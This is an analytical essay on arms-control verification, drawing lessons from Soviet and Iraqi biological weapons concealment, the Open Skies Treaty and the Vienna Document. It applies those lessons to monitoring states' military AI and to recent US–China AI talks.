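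After 1991 researchers could check how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had built, but the cost of those weapons remained in dispute. Officials rather than markets had set Soviet prices, so even accurate accounts would not have shown how much civilian production was given up to build a tank. In a 2003 paper listed in a bibliography by the blog Nintil, M. Harrison was still asking how much the Soviets had spent on defence. Noren also leaves open whether the slowdown after 1975 was a deliberate policy.

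The size of the Soviet economy was also uncertain. Critics said that the CIA treated Soviet goods as equal to American ones when they were often worse, which would make Soviet output look too large. Overvaluing civilian goods would also make defence's share of output look too small. For example, if defence took 15 out of a measured output of 100, its share would appear to be 15%, but if the civilian goods were so poor that output was really worth 75, the share would be 20%.

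The CIA was better at tracking the economy's direction. It reported slowing growth from the early 1960s, and Noren finds that its growth forecasts were remarkably accurate, though he compares them mainly with the CIA's own later estimates, which could share the same faults. The agency was less successful at predicting the political effects of the slowdown. In 1984, the year before Gorbachev took power, it thought there was little chance that by 1990 the slowdown would bring widespread unrest, significant liberalisation or leaders with very different aims abroad.

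### Applying the method to software

The building-block method involved counting and pricing, and the counting was much more reliable. For military AI, analysts can still count hardware such as drones and data centers, and some already estimate how much computing capacity a country has. But counting drones reveals little about the software inside them, just as counting Soviet divisions revealed little about how many soldiers they had. Counting copies of an AI model would also be of little use, because making more takes almost no effort.

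Pricing works even less well for software than it did for tanks. An analyst could still estimate what a rival paid for chips, electricity and engineers. But if one state spends $100 million training a targeting model from scratch and another spends $1 million adapting a public model with good battlefield data, the second model may be better. The first state would also spend about the same whether it loaded its model onto ten drones or 100,000.

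Software is mostly the product of research and development, the part of Soviet defence that the CIA could not estimate by adding up a list of objects. An analyst who knows little about a rival's AI models will be tempted to infer what the rival must have from what a sensible planner would want, as the estimators did in 1956.

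## How did the Soviet Union and Iraq hide weapons programs from inspectors?

The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme in ordinary-looking institutes and factories for about two decades from the early 1970s. Satellites could not see inside the buildings, and the Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons without providing for inspections. Iraq did have inspectors, but it still hid a biological programme from them until 1995. Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but after 1995 it could not prove this.

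### A civilian cover

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to expand their work on germ warfare, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). In 1973 they created Biopreparat, an organisation that ran about 40 biotechnology institutes and factories. On paper it belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for it and its head held the rank of lieutenant general, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999). Biopreparat also did real civilian research, so a visitor who found its scientists working on vaccines could not have told from that whether they also worked on weapons.

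The armed forces kept their own laboratories alongside Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the number of people involved at 65,000, but few of them knew much beyond their own work. Zilinskas says the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because nuclear weapons were legal. American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993 for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, which does not contain the words "biology" or "biological".

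The Soviet biological weapons programme grew partly because Moscow didn't believe Washington had ended its own. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the army destroy the weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists at compulsory briefings that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but the generals who wanted a bigger programme had no reason to correct it. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the false belief appears to have led Moscow to increase production of at least one weapon.

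Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had moved their weapons work to universities and private companies, which was close to what the Soviet Union was doing itself. A tour of a closed army laboratory could not disprove that suspicion.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt.

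American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals that the United States had collected in the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The meaning of this evidence became clear only after people started talking about an accident.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the case. He was sceptical. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

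In February 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, told President Bush that the Americans had been right. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

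This settled where the anthrax came from but didn't show why the military had it. Meselson estimated that very little had escaped, which left open the possibility that the laboratory was doing defensive research, as the convention allows. American analysts insisted the release must have been far larger. A former Soviet official later said Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

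### What the visitors saw

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence pointing to a Soviet biological weapons programme, but it didn't persuade their leaders to act. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account was detailed and credible enough that George Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited a joint team to visit.

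The two sides first had to negotiate the length of the visits, what the team could record and the boundaries of each site. These talks gave the Soviets time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. In January 1991 the British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes, which it chose because Pasechnik had described them.

At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials kept the team out of some laboratories and test chambers, claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said test chambers were for agricultural projects and milling machines were for grinding salt. The team could not study documents, and its hosts disputed its right to take samples.

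Moscow demanded return visits, and a Soviet team toured four American sites that December. The team included Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later took the name Ken Alibek. He defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the inspectors who visited their sites. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the full size of the programme became known only through the defections of 1989 and 1992.

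Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and said in an interview that some of his experts had tried to keep the truth from him. In September, Russia agreed in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, often called the Trilateral Agreement, to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The first step was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's institute. British and American observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the investigators then announced that nothing improper was going on.

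In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. Their hosts defined each site by its legal ownership, which put neighbouring buildings off limits. Russia offered to open some of these buildings if the visitors gave up access to other sites. The teams still found signs of weapons work since 1975, when the convention came into force, at three of the four sites. The signs included production lines in hardened buildings and safety measures far stricter than the declared work required.

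For its return visits to the United States, Russia chose two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits angered the American drug industry, and its anger contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft system for verifying the convention.

The process then gradually ended. Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes, and the Russian account that followed in October 1994 fell well short of their expectations. Western teams never got into any Russian military laboratory. The Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and got no reply. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) report in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that the two Western governments never obtained clear evidence that the programme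 had ended.

The visits were partly successful as a check on compliance. They confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places visited, which gave the two governments more reason to trust what he said about the rest. But they failed to measure Russia's strength, and Western experts came away disagreeing about whether the remaining programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

### A factory waiting for a war

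Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, shows why dormant capacity causes such disagreements. In 1982 the Soviet Union began building a weapons plant there behind Progress, a civilian biotechnology factory. Progress provided the plant with heat, electricity, skilled staff and cover. The plant took over work on anthrax from Sverdlovsk, and Alibek ran it for several years. Many townspeople suspected that the plant made biological weapons, and the town did not appear on public maps until 1995, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstans Stepnogorsk*.

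Bozheyeva and colleagues describe Stepnogorsk as one of six plants that Biopreparat kept in reserve to mass-produce biological weapons in a total war. The plant did research and small-scale production, but full production never took place, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*.

An inspector inside the plant could have learned a lot about its purpose. It had a chamber for testing munitions and underground bunkers, reportedly strong enough to survive a nuclear attack, with lines for filling weapons. A vaccine factory needs none of these, but much of the other equipment could have served a civilian plant equally well.

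Inspectors could also have roughly estimated the plant's capacity from its equipment. Western experts calculated that it could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months, while Wampler and Blanton give 220 days for the same amount. But these figures are the most Stepnogorsk could have made, and would have been the same if the plant had run at full speed for years. An inspector would have needed production records or former employees to learn that it hadn't, and access to secret plans in Moscow to learn when it was supposed to start.

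American specialists first visited in 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the plant belonged to Kazakhstan, which wanted their help. Kazakhstan tried to make medicines and syringes there, but the plant was so expensive to run that its products cost too much. In 1997 American specialists found that the buildings did not meet international standards for making drugs. Other Soviet factories might have failed the same test, so this doesn't prove that nobody ever meant to make medicines there. The United States eventually paid to dismantle the weapons equipment, and took down two of the main buildings in 2006.

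Soviet visitors to American sites also had to judge whether a plant was abandoned or on standby. At Pine Bluff, Arkansas, they saw old storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Russian visitors later saw a plant at Vigo, Indiana, that the Americans had equipped for germ warfare at the end of the Second World War and had never demolished because of the cost. Its equipment plainly dated from the 1940s. Age and decay are useful evidence that a factory has been abandoned rather than kept on standby, but only if its equipment is of a kind that decays.

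### Iraq's first deception

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee most of the work. UNSCOM had much wider rights than the teams in Russia, including access to military sites. Several people who had taken part in the Russian visits later worked for it. Iraq at first denied having a biological weapons programme, then admitted only to some research.

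Purchase records showed that Iraq was lying. It had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and said it was for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used only a fraction of a tonne a year, so UNSCOM asked where the rest had gone.

Inspectors subtract the material a country can account for from the amount it imported. If a country imports 50 tonnes, has 20 tonnes left in its warehouses and can show that its hospitals used one, 29 tonnes remain unexplained. That gap is much too large to be a clerical error, although it doesn't show what the country did with the material. Each time the country gives a false explanation, it also makes new claims that inspectors can check.

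In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, but denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so before UNSCOM had interviewed him, they admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. They also led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents, and claimed that Kamel had hidden everything without the government's knowledge.

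### Proving that nothing is left

Kamel also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, and he was largely right. Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991 without inspectors present or good records. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of American, British and Australian specialists, searched the country and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the early 1990s, although it thought Saddam hoped to revive some programmes once sanctions ended.

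A company can sometimes prove that a single site has not made weapons. In 1994 Russian visitors suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax. The company gave them the access they asked for and showed that it had never made any. Iraq, by contrast, had to show that no building in the country was being used to make banned weapons, and that its old weapons no longer existed.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that a round of inspections would have a 60% chance of finding them if they exist. If inspectors find nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 29%. A second, independent round with the same chance of success would lower it to about 14% if it also found nothing. But if the analyst thinks the state hides weapons so well that each round has only a 10% chance of finding them, two empty searches lower the estimate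 from 50% to just 45%.

A state with a record of deception therefore gets little credit when inspectors find nothing. Before the 2003 war, Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argued that Saddam could not be trusted to disarm because Iraq had lied to UNSCOM for years. At about the same time, a panel published by the Arms Control Association, also under the title *Disarming Iraq*, heard that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned capabilities even without its full cooperation. Both claims were right about the 1990s. Iraq's lies were a good reason to distrust its statements, but they were weak evidence that it still had weapons.

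New confessions did not help Iraq much either. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that if Saddam's government revealed more about its old programmes, it would confirm that it had been lying and make the end of sanctions less likely. If it kept denying them, the sanctions would stay too. By 2002, any admission of past deception would also strengthen the case for war.

Iraq's leaders also struggled to make their own officials help inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi records to show that this was much harder than outsiders realised, and that officials argued over what to disclose. Officials disobeying orders accounted for part of what Washington saw as a single policy of concealment.

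In the late 1990s, inspectors were investigating how Iraq hid things, which led them to the agencies that protected Saddam himself. Coe and Vaynman argue that this gave him a reason to block inspectors even with no weapons to hide. Many people have instead explained Iraq's obstruction as a bluff to make Saddam's enemies think he might still have weapons.

### Did insiders matter more than instruments?

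The Soviet case strongly supports the view that insiders matter more than satellite images and intercepted signals. Those sources had raised suspicion for years, but it was a defector's account that led to a confrontation between heads of government. The 1991 visits also depended on Pasechnik, who told the team where to go and what the equipment was for. Without him, the team would have found it harder to dismiss the story about grinding salt.

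Iraq is a less clear example. In July 1995, a month before Kamel fled, it admitted to producing biological agents because inspectors had the import figures. Kamel's departure then forced Iraq to disclose the rest. At Sverdlovsk, analysts learned what to look for from émigrés' rumours, but it took a map, wind records and tissue samples to convince a scientist who distrusted the witnesses.

Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball invented a story that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He told it to German intelligence, and the United States used it to argue for war in 2003. Kamel told the truth about the destroyed weapons but did not change many minds, because governments found it easier to believe defectors who confirmed their fears.

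Even an honest insider knows only part of a weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked every former Soviet weapons scientist they interviewed how the military planned to use the weapons. None had a high enough clearance to know, so they could offer only educated guesses. This limits insiders' value most when inspectors are trying to establish whether a programme has ended, since someone who saw one laboratory close can't rule out that another is still running.

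Insiders did more than instruments to start investigations and to explain what a site was for, while physical evidence and purchase records were better for settling disputes. Insiders therefore matter more than instruments for discovering a secret programme, but not for proving that one has gone.

### Would the same evidence expose hidden software?

Someone who worked on a military AI model could describe its purpose, how it performed in trials and what defeated it. They might also bring a copy of the weights, which would let a rival test the model directly and learn far more than it could from a scientist's memories of a factory. But the rival would still have to confirm that the copy was the version in service, rather than an abandoned one or one planted by the other side's intelligence service.

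A military AI programme may also have fewer people who could defect. The Soviet programme was enormous, yet Pasechnik did not defect until 16 years after Biopreparat was created. A few dozen engineers could adapt a public model for targeting, and a government could watch all of them closely. But AI engineers have skills that foreign companies want, so they may find it easier to leave.

Chips and electricity are the nearest equivalent of growth medium. If a country buys far more of them than its declared projects need, inspectors can ask about the difference, as UNSCOM did. This could help expose a large training run but not a small one, because the missing amount would fall within the normal error of the accounts. The method also doesn't work for detecting extra copies of a model's weights, because making even a thousand more uses almost nothing.

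AI projects also leave many documents, including logs of training runs, test results and a dated history of every change to the code. Iraq could not easily have forged half a million pages quickly, and inspectors could compare them with physical remains and suppliers' records. A government with a good language model could now invent a consistent archive with far less effort. Digital records would therefore be most convincing if inspectors could check them against something outside the government's control, such as a supplier's invoices or a copy that the state had handed over before anyone asked questions.

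Physical samples have the weakest counterpart in AI. Tissue from people who died in 1979 could still show what had killed them 13 years later. Inspectors can examine a model by running it, but only if its owner gives them the right file, and the owner can replace that file in seconds. A secret military AI program would also lack distinctive buildings like the bunkers at Stepnogorsk, since a computer that trains medical models can also train military ones.

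The difference matters most when a state says it has disarmed. Iraq could at least take inspectors to the places where it had blown up its bombs and let them dig for fragments. Deleting a model leaves no fragments, and no search of the state's computers can rule out a copy on a drive somewhere else.

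## What have rivals agreed to let each other observe?

The Western teams that visited Soviet laboratories were looking for weapons their hosts denied having. In the early 1990s, many of the same governments also agreed to more routine observation of their ordinary forces. The Treaty on Open Skies let members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact photograph each other's territory from the air. Under the Vienna Document, states agreed to exchange data on their armed forces and invite foreign officers to watch large exercises. Both are confidence-building measures, since neither limits any weapon.

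### How an Open Skies flight works

President Eisenhower suggested mutual overflights to the Soviet Union in 1955, and President George Bush revived the idea in 1989, according to *Open Skies*, a history by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Twenty-six states signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it came into force in 2002.

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) gives each state one annual quota for the observation flights it must accept and another for those it may make. The United States had to accept up to 42, as did Russia and Belarus, counted as one party. Germany must accept up to 12 and Portugal up to two. No state may make more flights in total than it has to accept.

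A flight follows a fixed procedure:

1. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice that it is coming. It doesn't have to say where it wants to fly.
2. When the aircraft lands, the host checks that covers have been blocking the sensors. It can then inspect the aircraft.
3. The visitors hand over their route at least 24 hours before take-off. The host can propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but it can't put any place off limits.
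4. The host's monitors fly on board, with one at each station that controls a sensor.
5. Both sides watch as the crew seals the film. The host gets a copy, and any other member can buy one.

The host has three days to prepare for a visit, but may have only one day after it learns the route. The visitors must finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving.

The treaty also limits how much detail the sensors can show. Cameras must not be able to separate objects less than 30 centimetres apart, a limit that still lets observers tell a tank from a lorry. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members. The aircraft can't carry equipment for intercepting radio signals, send pictures home during the flight or circle over one spot.

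These rules largely solve a problem that Daley raises about monitoring AI: how a state can check what foreign inspectors have collected from it. The host can test the cameras over a target, watch the people operating them and keep a copy of every picture. It also knows in advance which secrets a camera with 30-centimetre resolution can't reveal. But it can't be sure where the pictures go afterwards, which contributed to Russia's withdrawal.

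### Disputes and withdrawals

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made 1,580 flights by the time Russia left, including 646 by Russia and 449 over it, according to a Russian statement in Lokmat Times' *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty*. In fair weather, one flight could typically cover 30 to 50 military sites, according to *Open Skies in turbulence*. Most flights went smoothly, but a few sensitive places caused lasting disputes.

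Davis gives the best account of these disputes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. From 2010, Russia banned flights along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border, and Russia argued that the regions were independent states that had never joined. Georgia considers them part of its territory, and in 2012 closed its airspace to Russian observation flights.

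In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies Treaty observation flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The treaty allows flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia complained that a Polish aircraft had flown back and forth over Kaliningrad and disrupted the exclave's only international airport. Other members said the limit broke the treaty.

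The United States announced restrictions of its own in 2017, including a limit on flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet. In 2018 the quarrel between Georgia and Russia kept members from agreeing on quotas, and no regular flights took place. The United States also delayed approval of Russia's new digital cameras that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). In 2019 Russia refused to let a Canadian–American flight photograph a military exercise, citing safety.

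The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020. The Trump administration cited Russia's violations, though no other member suggested they were serious enough to endanger the treaty. Russia could no longer photograph the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. Moscow demanded legally binding promises that they wouldn't, as Graef describes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

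The Russian Foreign Ministry estimated that the Open Skies Treaty would cover about 80% less territory without the United States and Russia, according to TASS's *Zone of Treaty on Open Skies will decline by 80%* (2021). The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining members, including Ukraine and Belarus. But NATO members don't fly over each other, and almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus.

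### The Vienna Document

OSCE states first adopted the Vienna Document in 1990, and the OSCE's *Key documents* still lists the 2011 version as current. Every December, officials meet in Vienna to exchange figures on their troops, units and major weapons, according to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*. They also share their defence plans and budgets.

States must announce exercises that involve at least 9,000 troops, normally 42 days ahead. They must also let other states observe exercises that involve at least 13,000. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives both thresholds.

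Foreign officers can check some of what a state reports. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year, which let other states look for exercises it should have announced. It must also accept evaluation visits, in which officers go to a base and compare what they find with the December figures. A state has to accept one such visit a year for every 60 units it has declared, up to 15.

Large exercises can escape these rules. A state doesn't have to announce an exercise in advance if it hasn't told the troops either. This exception lets armies test whether their units can fight at short notice, but it can also provide cover for an attack. In February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise involving about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea.

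A state can also divide a large exercise into smaller ones under separate commands. Three exercises of 8,000 troops need no announcement, although they involve 24,000 troops in total. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the threshold for observers. NATO said the real number was much higher. The total depended partly on whether it included other exercises that Russia was holding at the same time.

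In 2012 the OSCE's parliamentary assembly considered a resolution to lower the thresholds. Governments did agree to announce some smaller exercises, but full updates to the document stopped after Russia and Ukraine began fighting in 2014, according to the wiki article *Vienna Document*. Inspections continued for a while, and 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine by October 2014.

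The document also allows any state to demand an explanation of unusual troop movements, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. In February 2022, with Russian forces massed near its borders, Ukraine made such a demand, but Russia did not answer in time. Ukraine then asked for a meeting with Russia and the other OSCE states, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

Russia told the OSCE in January 2023 that it would no longer supply its annual data under the Vienna Document (European Pravda, *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE*, 2023). The document still exists, but the state that most of its members want to watch has stopped reporting. In *From crisis to strategy*, Graef (2025) says the relevance of such measures depends on ending the war in Ukraine, but thinks the OSCE could still help states reassess the rules on exercises.

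### What did this add to satellites?

Open Skies pictures were seldom sharper than those the United States could get from its own satellites, but most members had little or no access to satellites. Davis says the flights gave small and medium-sized European states an independent source of intelligence. These states didn't need their own aircraft either, and nine countries shared a single set of cameras in a pod that they moved from one aircraft to another.

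Aircraft can also fly under clouds, and the observers can choose their route, while a satellite has to follow its orbit. Open Skies pictures are easier to use in a dispute, too, because both sides have the same picture from a camera that both have tested. A government that publishes a spy satellite's picture may reveal how good the satellite is, and its opponents may call the picture a fake.

Some of these advantages have shrunk because anyone can now buy detailed satellite images. The OSCE's own history said in 2012 that better satellites were making the flights less and less worthwhile, but that flights were still cheaper.

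Officers who visit a base can learn things that overhead cameras can't show, such as how many soldiers live in the barracks. American analysts once overestimated the size of the Soviet army because they had a good count of its divisions but didn't know how many men were in them. Under the Vienna Document, states declare their manpower and visitors can check the figures, but only for a few units a year, and the host knows about each visit in advance.

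### Strength, intention or goodwill?

Open Skies flights showed where forces were and how many vehicles stood in the open. CSIS's *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty* adds that the flights could show readiness, because heat-sensitive equipment can detect how much fuel is in a parked aircraft. The treaty allows infrared sensors, but Graef reports that by 2021 members were using only optical and video cameras, so they probably had this ability more in theory than in practice.

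Neither agreement showed how well an army would fight. Russia had been reporting its troops and weapons to the OSCE for years, but most analysts still expected it to defeat Ukraine quickly in 2022.

The rules on exercises are more useful for judging intentions. A government planning a surprise attack has a good reason to keep observers away, so letting them in is somewhat reassuring. A refusal is more worrying if peaceful governments rarely refuse.

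A government's refusal to explain troops near a border is a much better warning of attack when states usually obey the rules. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the troops are there to attack, and that a government planning an attack would refuse to explain them nine times out of ten. If peaceful governments refuse only one time in ten, a refusal should raise the analyst's estimate to 69%. If peaceful governments refuse six times in ten, it should raise the estimate only to 27%.

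By 2022 Russia had been avoiding or restricting observation for years, so Ukraine could learn less from Russia's silence than if it had usually cooperated. Satellites could already show the troops. The Vienna Document added a formal chance for Russia to explain why they were there, though the explanation might have been false.

The agreements showed more than goodwill, because they kept working for some time after relations had soured. Western inspectors were active in Ukraine in 2014, and Open Skies flights over Russia continued for years after it annexed Crimea. But cooperation depended on each government's continued consent, and Russia withdrew its consent to the flights two months before it invaded Ukraine.

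### What could an AI version exchange?

States could try similar exchanges for military AI without agreeing to limit it:

| Existing measure | AI version | What a rival could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual data on units and weapons | A list of AI systems in service | Which tasks the other side gives to AI | Visitors can count drones but can't see which model is on board |
| Notice of large exercises | Notice of large training runs | When a powerful new model may appear | Many useful military models need only small runs |
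| Observers at exercises | Observers at weapons trials | The least that a system can do | The host may choose easy conditions |
| Explanations of unusual activity | Reports of AI incidents | Whether the other side calls an event an accident | A state that ordered an attack can say the same thing |

Incident reports would probably be the easiest to agree on. A navy can say that one of its drones malfunctioned without explaining how the drone works. The report may help even if nobody can check it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, unverifiable messages can sometimes keep the peace if true aggressors are rare enough.

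Notice of training runs would be open to the same tricks as notice of exercises. Suppose states agree to announce any run that uses more than 100 units of computing power. A developer could stop at 95, or divide the work into several runs and count each one separately. It could also honestly announce a run of 500 units for a civilian model, then adapt the model for targeting with a run of two units. The second run would fall below the threshold, so the rival would not be told about it.

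A list of AI systems would be hard to check, and states might disagree about what belongs on it. New software doesn't change how many tanks an army has, but the army could describe the same targeting program as one system, as 50 systems in 50 kinds of vehicle, or as an update to something it declared last year. Negotiators would need to define what counts as one system before the totals could be meaningful.

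Observed trials come closest to verifying capabilities. Rivals could apply the Open Skies idea of an agreed sensor to these trials. Both sides would agree on a test in advance, know how much detail it could reveal, and keep a copy of the results. The host could then work out what the visitors would learn before letting them in.

Test results can be more dangerous to share than photographs, since a list of the vehicles that a targeting model failed to recognise would help an enemy hide. The host would want to share only a rough result, such as an overall score, so the visitors would learn less about how the system might perform against their own forces. Both sides would also have to agree on new tests as the technology changed, and the dispute over Russia's digital cameras suggests that even a routine change of equipment can become a political quarrel.

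### What governments have agreed in practice

In recent years, governments have given up more of this kind of observation than they have added. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, and the two sides regularly exchanged data on their missiles and bombers. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, saying it would still respect the treaty's limits, but American inspectors could not visit Russian bases to check. The treaty expired in February 2026. SIPRI notes that it was the last one limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons.

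The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they have agreed to let each other observe very little. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, the official talks then lapsed, although unofficial ones continued.

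Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

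Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which could make the two sides less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power, or include any means of verification or enforcement.

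The agreements are still modest by that standard. The announced channel covers only one of the exchanges in the table, incident reports. Neither the United States nor China has promised to list its military AI systems, announce its training runs or invite the other to a trial. The channel might help to explain a malfunction, but neither country would learn from it how good the other's targeting models are.

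*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical advice on shared problems, such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, without trying to negotiate an arms control deal. Advice on how to make a system more reliable may be safer to share than a description of the system, and it would reveal less about either side's strength.

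An unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts has produced more specific proposals. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since 2019. Brookings published two participants' recommendations in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. If an autonomous system started one by mistake, the victim might not be able to tell that nobody had ordered it.

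Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that control them. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity on its network and the other country mistook the response for an attack, officials could quickly call to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that they were still investigating it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

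A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. She says they avoid talking to Washington until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Automated systems could do a great deal of damage in that time.

The proposals would also be hard to verify. A hotline needs no inspectors, but checking a ban on autonomous cyberattacks would require knowing what goes on inside secret software. After an attack, the victim could look for signs of who launched it, but the best evidence that a human gave the order would be a command log controlled by the attacker.

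In November 2026, President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

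These statements include no way to check whether either side is keeping its word. They also don't specify what each side would have to do to keep it. One army might require an officer to approve each target, while another might let an officer approve a whole day's attacks in advance, and both could say that a human was involved. Jiang had warned about this in September and proposed that the two countries first agree on what "meaningful human control" means.

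## What do factories, data centers and released models reveal?

The United States and China have agreed to show each other very little of their military AI, so each still relies mainly on its own monitoring of the other. Analysts can photograph data centers and drone factories from orbit, trace shipments of chips and motors, and test any model a company releases. With good images, they can often estimate a data center's computing capacity to within a factor of about two, but it is much harder to convert that figure into military strength.

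### From rooftop fans to chips

AI chips use a lot of electricity, and almost all of it turns into heat. A modern rack of these chips, a cabinet about two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. Most AI data centers therefore need rows of big fans on the roof or beside the building, and analysts can count the fans in satellite images.

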